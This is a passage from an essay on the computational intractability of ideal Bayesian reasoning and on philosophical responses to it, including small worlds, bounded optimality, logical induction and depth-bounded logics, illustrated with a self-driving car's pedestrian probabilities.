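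Each calculation, however, measures only one slow method. *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* (Staffel) points out that Harman was wrong to assume that an agent must store every conditional probability. If thirty alarms depend only on whether there is a pedestrian, a Bayesian network needs just 61 numbers: one prior for the pedestrian and two probabilities for each alarm. Satisfiability solvers also seldom go through a whole truth table. The hardness theorems are stronger than either calculation because they cover every method. *Humility and Complexity* (Greco 2025) says that Cooper's 1990 proof arguably vindicated Harman.

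Greco nevertheless denies that agents should give up probabilities, because yes-or-no beliefs lead to the same difficulty. Daniel Dennett tells a story about three robots, none of which uses probabilities. The first rescues its spare battery from a room by pulling out the wagon that holds it, but the wagon also holds a bomb. Its designers then build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its actions, and it is still deducing irrelevant ones when the bomb explodes. A third is busy listing all the implications it should ignore.

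In Greco's answer, the agent first picks a small set of possibilities, which Leonard Savage called a small world, and then reasons about them with probabilities. A poker player, for example, considers which of the 52 standard cards an opponent might hold and ignores the possibility of a card from another deck. A small world with 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, few enough that a computer can add up their probabilities exactly.

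The drawback is that everything outside the small world gets probability zero, and conditioning cannot raise it. Greco replies that an open-minded agent is willing to replace its small world when something unforeseen happens. But nobody has a good account of how an agent should choose a small world or when it should replace it, and Greco calls this stage a black box. If the car's small world leaves out the child behind the van, an exact calculation in the second stage will not correct the omission.

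### Getting closer to the ideal

Defenders of the ideal can deny that agents need not meet it just because they cannot. A proof with a subtle error is invalid even if nobody alive could have found it. David Christensen similarly defends Bayesian rationality as an ideal for evaluating beliefs, even though finite agents will never fully meet it.

Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* explains why it would matter to come closer to ideal rationality. According to Jackson's *Settling the Unsettled*, Staffel distinguishes goods that only the winner gets, such as a dream job, from goods that come by degrees, such as knowing a language. Staffel argues that rationality comes by degrees.

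Suppose an agent's probability for "pedestrian" is 0.6 and its probability for "no pedestrian" is 0.5. The agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if there is a pedestrian, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if there is not. If it buys both, it pays $1.10 and gets back exactly $1, so it loses 10 cents whether or not there is a pedestrian. If the agent lowers the first probability to 0.55, it loses only 5 cents.

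Becoming coherent can also make an agent more accurate. A common measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared differences between the agent's probabilities and the truth, counting "true" as 1 and "false" as 0. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.6 to there being a pedestrian and 0.5 to there being none. If it changes these to 0.55 and 0.45, its inaccuracy falls from 0.41 to 0.405 if there is a pedestrian, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if there is not. But if it changes them to 0.9 and 0.1, which are also coherent, its inaccuracy rises to 1.62 when there is no pedestrian. Staffel claims a guaranteed improvement only for certain ways of becoming coherent.

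Greco objects that an ideal is of little use to an agent that is built differently. If Harman is right that people have only yes-or-no beliefs, advice about ideal degrees of belief is like advice about flapping wings for the designer of an aeroplane. The objection doesn't apply to a car that calculates with probabilities, but without the ideal value the car cannot calculate how far its own value is from it. Even checking whether a list of probabilities for logical formulas is coherent is NP-complete.

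Staffel replies that the theory evaluates thinkers and does not tell them how to reason. Jackson finds this disappointing in an account of rationality for non-ideal thinkers. A designer can still use the theory to compare methods. On small test cases with known exact values, the designer can measure each method's error. A method with a proven error bound lets the designer extend the comparison to larger cases.

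Staffel also distinguishes between a degree of belief that is rational to have and one that is held rationally. Jackson describes a logic student who has not noticed that a formula is a tautology. Bayesian norms require the student to give it a probability of 1, but many people would find 0.5 more reasonable. Staffel says that 1 is the rational probability to have, but that a student who merely guesses it does not hold it rationally. Similarly, the car's 0.3 differs from the 0.4 that its evidence supports, but the car may have reached 0.3 by a sound method. Jackson doubts that evidence can support a conclusion that a thinker could never reach, even with unlimited time.

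### Outright beliefs as a shortcut

People often simplify a problem by treating something likely as certain. In Staffel's example, you are wondering whether it will rain at a tennis match but have forgotten where the match is. New York and Boston each have probability 0.48 and Los Angeles has 0.04. The probabilities of rain in the three cities are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1, so the exact probability of rain is 0.772. If you rule out Los Angeles, you can average the rain probabilities for New York and Boston and get 0.8.

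John Harsanyi, and later Roger Clarke, suggested that people do this by what Staffel calls pseudo-conditionalization. The thinker updates as if new evidence had ruled out Los Angeles and rescales the other probabilities. Staffel rejects the proposal, both as a description of human thinking and as a norm. Outright beliefs are supposed to save effort, but pseudo-conditionalization uses the same procedure as ordinary conditioning, which is intractable in general.

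A thinker could skip the rescaling. In another of Staffel's examples, a proposition *A* has probability 0.96, made up of 0.86 for "*A* and *B*" and 0.10 for "*A* and not *B*". A thinker who treats *A* as certain but leaves the other two numbers alone is slightly incoherent, because those numbers should now add up to 1 and still add up to 0.96. Conditioning on a proposition of probability 0.96 cannot change any other probability by more than 0.04, so skipping the rescaling leaves each number within 0.04 of its correct value.

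The limit is much less reassuring when an agent makes many assumptions. Suppose the car is uncertain about 100 yes-or-no facts and treats 70 of them as settled, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. The number of states falls from $2^{100}$ to $2^{30}$, about a billion. But if the errors are independent, there is a 51% chance that at least one assumption is false.

Kinney (2025), in *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning*, proposes a tractable version of pseudo-conditionalization. The agent's outright beliefs are about which propositions influence which, not about whether the propositions are true. If the agent takes for granted that one variable has no influence on another, the link between them is removed from its Bayesian network. For example, variable elimination takes roughly 840 million steps on a square grid of 400 yes-or-no variables, which has treewidth 20. If the agent ignores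 every vertical link except those in one column, the grid becomes a tree, and the calculation takes about 1,600 steps.

This replaces one risk with another, because the ignored links may matter. The agent also has to decide which links to ignore, and finding the best network within a treewidth limit above 1 is NP-hard. A designer could make that choice in advance for a car, but people would have to learn it or use a rule of thumb.

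### Why approximation is not enough

Cognitive scientists who model the mind as Bayesian also have to explain how a brain could do exact inference if it is intractable. A common answer is that the brain approximates it, for instance by sampling. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij reply in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximating these computations is also intractable when the inputs are unrestricted. Dagum and Luby's theorem about additive error is one such intractability result.

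Kwisthout and colleagues allow that brains might use sampling or heuristics, but they argue that saying "the brain approximates" does not explain how it could be fast enough. A modeller also has to say which inputs the brain can handle, such as networks of low treewidth or problems with few observations.

A theorist who defends a model by arguing that the hard inputs are artificial, and that a brain might never meet them, should state what the natural inputs have in common so that experimenters can test the claim. If a model is fast only when treewidth is at most 5, people should become slower or less accurate on problems with higher treewidth. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues describe how explanations of behaviour as rational could meet such a tractability constraint. On their view, a theorist can still say people behave "as if" they were solving a problem rationally, without assigning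 them an impossible computation.

This also affects Greco's defence of probabilities, which relies partly on the claim that approximate inference need not be intractable. For unrestricted networks, that claim is false unless P equals NP. Greco's small worlds are a better basis for the argument, because limiting the number of possibilities restricts the input.

It is also unclear what it means for a mind to approximate a computation. Someone who always repeats the base rate will be close to the posterior whenever the evidence is weak, even though they ignore the evidence. Levy (2025), in *Approximating Bayes?*, considers three interpretations of the claim that the mind approximates Bayesian inference and finds problems with each.

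### Judging the program

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed in 1995 that the standard should apply to the agent's program. Let $L_M$ be the set of programs that can run on machine *M*, and let *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) be the expected value of what happens when program *l* runs on *M* in a class of environments **E**. A bounded-optimal program is one that achieves

$$\max_{l\in L_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

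The value includes the consequences of thinking for too long, so there is no regress in which the agent must decide how long to think, then how long to spend deciding that, and so on.

Suppose a car meets 1,000 objects, of which 100 are pedestrians, and has half a second to start braking each time. Exact inference takes two seconds, so its answer always comes too late. A sampling program answers in a twentieth of a second and misclassifies 2% of pedestrians and 2% of other objects. A trivial program always brakes. The last two columns give the total loss, measured in needless stops, under two assumptions about how many needless stops are as bad as one collision.

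| Program | Pedestrians hit | Needless stops | Cost if a collision equals 100 stops | Cost if it equals 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Sampling | 2 | 18 | 218 | 2,018 |
| Always brake | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

Exact inference is the worst program in both cases, although its beliefs are perfect. If a collision is as bad as 1,000 needless stops, the best of the three programs has no degrees of belief at all. (A sampling program that brakes at lower probabilities might do better still.)

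The main difficulty is finding the bounded-optimal program. There are $2^{1000}$ programs of 1,000 bits, and comparing them may be far harder than computing one degree of belief. Russell and Subramanian reply in part that the designer does this work in advance, with more time than the agent has. They also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, with some fixed increase in the machine's speed or size, it would do at least as well on all sufficiently complex problems as the best program does on the original machine.

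The weaker standard allows simple constructions. If an agent does not know its deadline, it can run an inference program with a limit of 1 millisecond, then 2, then 4, and so on. Whenever the deadline comes, the last completed run was allowed at least a quarter of the elapsed time, so a machine four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline.

Resource rationality applies the same idea to people. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, who developed it, look for the mental strategy that best balances the quality of decisions against the time and effort of thinking. *One and Done?*, a 2014 paper by Edward Vul and colleagues, argues that deciding from very few samples can be best.

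For example, suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that the left of two roads is faster. A driver who cannot calculate this draws possible outcomes from the posterior and takes the road that is faster in most of them. With one draw, the driver picks the faster road 58% of the time. Three draws raise this to 61% and five to 63%, while an exact calculation would give 70%. One draw is best if the driver would give up two percentage points of success to avoid each draw, and five are best if the driver would give up only one.

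Critics say that a theorist could make almost any behaviour look optimal by choosing suitable penalties for computation after observing the behaviour. The theory is testable only if the penalties come from independent measurements, or if penalties estimated from one task predict behaviour in another.

An agent can also make good decisions without having accurate beliefs. After one draw, the proportion of draws in favour of the left road is either 0 or 1. That may be enough for the driver to choose a road, but it is useless to a passenger who asks how likely it is that the left road is faster. Bounded optimality is therefore a poor standard for a system that reports probabilities to other people, unless the designer counts the accuracy of the reports as part of the value.

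### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out a standard for the beliefs themselves. The standard applies to an agent that is uncertain about logical and mathematical claims because it has not had time to prove or disprove them.

On each day *n*, the agent sets prices from 0 to 1 for logical sentences, and the price of a sentence is the agent's degree of belief in it. A theorem prover slowly extends a list of proved sentences. Traders are programs that buy and sell sentences at the agent's prices and run in time polynomial in *n*. A trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of truth values that the prover has not yet ruled out. A trader exploits the agent if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The agent meets the logical induction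 criterion if no trader exploits it.

If the agent prices a sentence at 0.6 and its negation at 0.5, a trader can sell both for a sure profit of 0.1. An agent that kept making such mistakes would let a trader profit without limit, so under the criterion these mistakes must shrink toward zero. The agent also has to learn patterns before the proofs are found. If a fast program lists theorems whose proofs take very long to find, the agent eventually gives each theorem a price near 1 by the time it appears on the list. If no fast method can predict a far-off digit of π, the price of "this digit is 7" should be about 0.1.

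Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion but is too slow to use in practice. On each day $n$, it searches through lists of prices until it finds one at which a particular combination of traders can gain at most $2^{-n}$. With 20 sentences and prices that are multiples of 0.01, there are already about $10^{40}$ lists, and the algorithm needs ever finer prices. Such a slow algorithm can still meet the criterion because the criterion limits only the traders' computation.

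The criterion also does not constrain what the agent believes by any particular date. If the prices of the first million days were replaced with random numbers, the agent would still meet the criterion, because a trader can make only a limited profit in a million days. The criterion therefore cannot be used to judge whether the car's 0.3 was reasonable. Its value is theoretical. It proves that an agent can have well-behaved degrees of belief about mathematics without already knowing every theorem.

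### Limiting the depth of reasoning

Another approach is to limit how many steps of reasoning count towards a belief. *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (Baldi and Hosni, 2022) illustrates this with a puzzle by Hector Levesque. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried, and if she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. More than 80% of people answer incorrectly, and most of them say that the facts do not settle the question.

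Solving the puzzle requires splitting one question into two cases. In a depth-bounded logic, an agent of depth *k* can nest at most *k* such splits, so an agent of depth 1 can solve the puzzle but an agent of depth 0 cannot. As *k* grows, the agent can draw more of the conclusions of ordinary logic, and eventually all of them.

Baldi and Hosni (2020), in *Depth-bounded Belief functions*, combine this logic with Dempster-Shafer theory. They attach mass to statements instead of sets of states. The belief in φ at depth *k* is the total mass of the statements from which an agent of depth *k* can derive φ:

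$$B_k(\varphi)=\sum_{\alpha\,\vdash_k\,\varphi}m(\alpha)$$

Suppose a witness reports all the facts in the puzzle with certainty 0.9. At depth 0, the statement "a married person is looking at an unmarried person" has belief 0 and plausibility 1. At depth 1, its belief rises to 0.9. Baldi and Hosni prove that if the statements with mass stay the same, the interval between belief and plausibility never widens as depth increases. An agent of depth 0 with no information about Anne can even have a belief below 1 in "Anne is married or Anne is not married".

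For any fixed *k*, a polynomial-time algorithm can check whether one statement follows from another at depth *k*, but this does not make the belief functions tractable. Baldi and Hosni acknowledge in the 2020 paper that their belief functions may be harder to specify than ordinary ones, because logically equivalent statements can have different masses. The 2022 paper approximates probability instead and proves tractability under additional restrictions.

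An agent given a short list of masses can compute a degree of belief with one derivation for each statement on the list. But the list becomes long when the agent combines many reports. In the reduction that proves Dempster's rule #P-hard, checking what any one combination of reports implies is easy. The problem is hard because there are exponentially many combinations to add up, so limiting the depth of each derivation does not remove the difficulty.

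In *A Logic of Limited Belief with Introspection Based on Possible Worlds* (2026), Lakemeyer and Levesque define levels for yes-or-no beliefs. Level 0 contains little more than what is explicitly in the agent's knowledge base. Each further level adds a round of resolution, a rule that combines two clauses and removes a variable that appears in both but is negated in only one. From "*p* or *q*" and "not-*p* or *q*", one round gives *q*, so the agent believes *q* at level 1 but not at level 0.

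If the knowledge base is a list of clauses, then for a fixed level and a query of fixed size, deciding whether the agent believes the query takes time polynomial in the size of the knowledge base. The polynomial can still be very large, because each round may combine every pair of clauses. Starting from 1,000 clauses, three rounds could in principle produce about $10^{22}$ clauses.

Lakemeyer and Levesque's new paper extends their 2020 logic to an agent's beliefs about its own beliefs. At level *k*, the agent knows what it does and does not believe at that level and all lower ones. If it does not believe a statement at level *k*, it has no view on whether it would believe the statement at level *k* + 1, because finding out would take extra work.

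They also consider an agent that can take it for granted that its beliefs are consistent. This assumption makes the problem hard again. Such an agent believes at level 0 that it does not believe "not ψ" at level 1 exactly when its knowledge base implies the statement ψ, however indirectly. Computing its beliefs about itself therefore amounts to full logical reasoning, which is co-NP-complete, meaning as hard as recognising formulas that have no solution. A norm that requires only guaranteed consistency can thus be as demanding as one that requires an agent to know everything its beliefs imply.

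### From worst cases to norms

The argument from hardness to norms has a gap. Because the hardness theorems are about worst cases, they do not show that an agent cannot find the exact degree of belief for the evidence it has now. Staffel makes the same point about Cooper's theorem. (Staffel also explains NP-hardness as meaning that a nondeterministic machine can solve the problem in polynomial time. That is true of every problem in NP, including easy ones.)

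Whether the argument needs typical cases to be hard depends on the norm. If "ought" implies "can", the rule "always hold the exact degree of belief, whatever the evidence" fails if the agent cannot compute that degree for even one body of evidence. Worst-case hardness makes such evidence likely to exist for an agent that has to handle large inputs, although the theorem doesn't specify the input size at which the difficulty begins.

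The stronger conclusion, that everyday reasoning should not be judged against exact values, requires typical cases to be hard. The theorems do not show that they are, and much everyday reasoning involves very small problems. Jackson notes that people often commit the base rate fallacy, in which they neglect how common something was before the evidence. In the first pedestrian example, where the posterior is 0.31, someone who makes this mistake might answer 0.8. #P-hardness does not excuse the mistake, because the correct calculation has only two terms in its denominator.

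The argument does not rule out a more limited norm, that an agent should hold the exact degree of belief when the structure of the evidence makes it easy to compute. To follow this norm, the agent must be able to recognise such evidence quickly. It can recognise hierarchies quickly by comparing the reports in pairs. When a formula has no obvious structure, it is harder to know in advance whether a solver will finish in time, so the norm has to allow the agent to run the solver for a while and switch to another method if it has not finished.

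Typical cases are also the wrong guide when someone else chooses the evidence. An attacker who knows how a system combines reports could send it reports that overlap in ways that make the calculation slow. Hard cases that rarely occur by chance would then become common, so a designer cannot dismiss them as rare.

### Questions for a deployed system

Suppose a manufacturer says that its car "has a degree of belief of 0.17 that a pedestrian is ahead". One should first ask whether this is a probability or a Dempster-Shafer belief, since 0.17 leaves very different amounts for "no pedestrian" in the two cases. Then there are four questions about how the car computes it:

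- For which inputs does the method work? The answer should give limits that someone can check, such as the number of reports, the treewidth of the network or the range of the training data. "Normal driving conditions" is not such a limit. It also matters whether the car itself checks that its current evidence is within the limits.
- What kind of error does the number have? An additive error of 0.01 matters little for a value of 0.17, but it would make a reported value of 0.001 almost meaningless. The manufacturer should also say whether the bound is a theorem or an average from tests, and whether it holds for every input or only with high probability.
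- How long does the calculation take? The average time is not enough. At 30 frames a second, a method that misses its deadline once in 100,000 frames does so about once an hour.
- What does the car do when the method fails? If the calculation runs out of time, the car could repeat its last answer, report a wide interval, switch to a simpler method or brake. If the method can fail without any sign of trouble, as a particle filter can, the car needs a separate safeguard that does not depend on the number, such as slowing down wherever its view is blocked.
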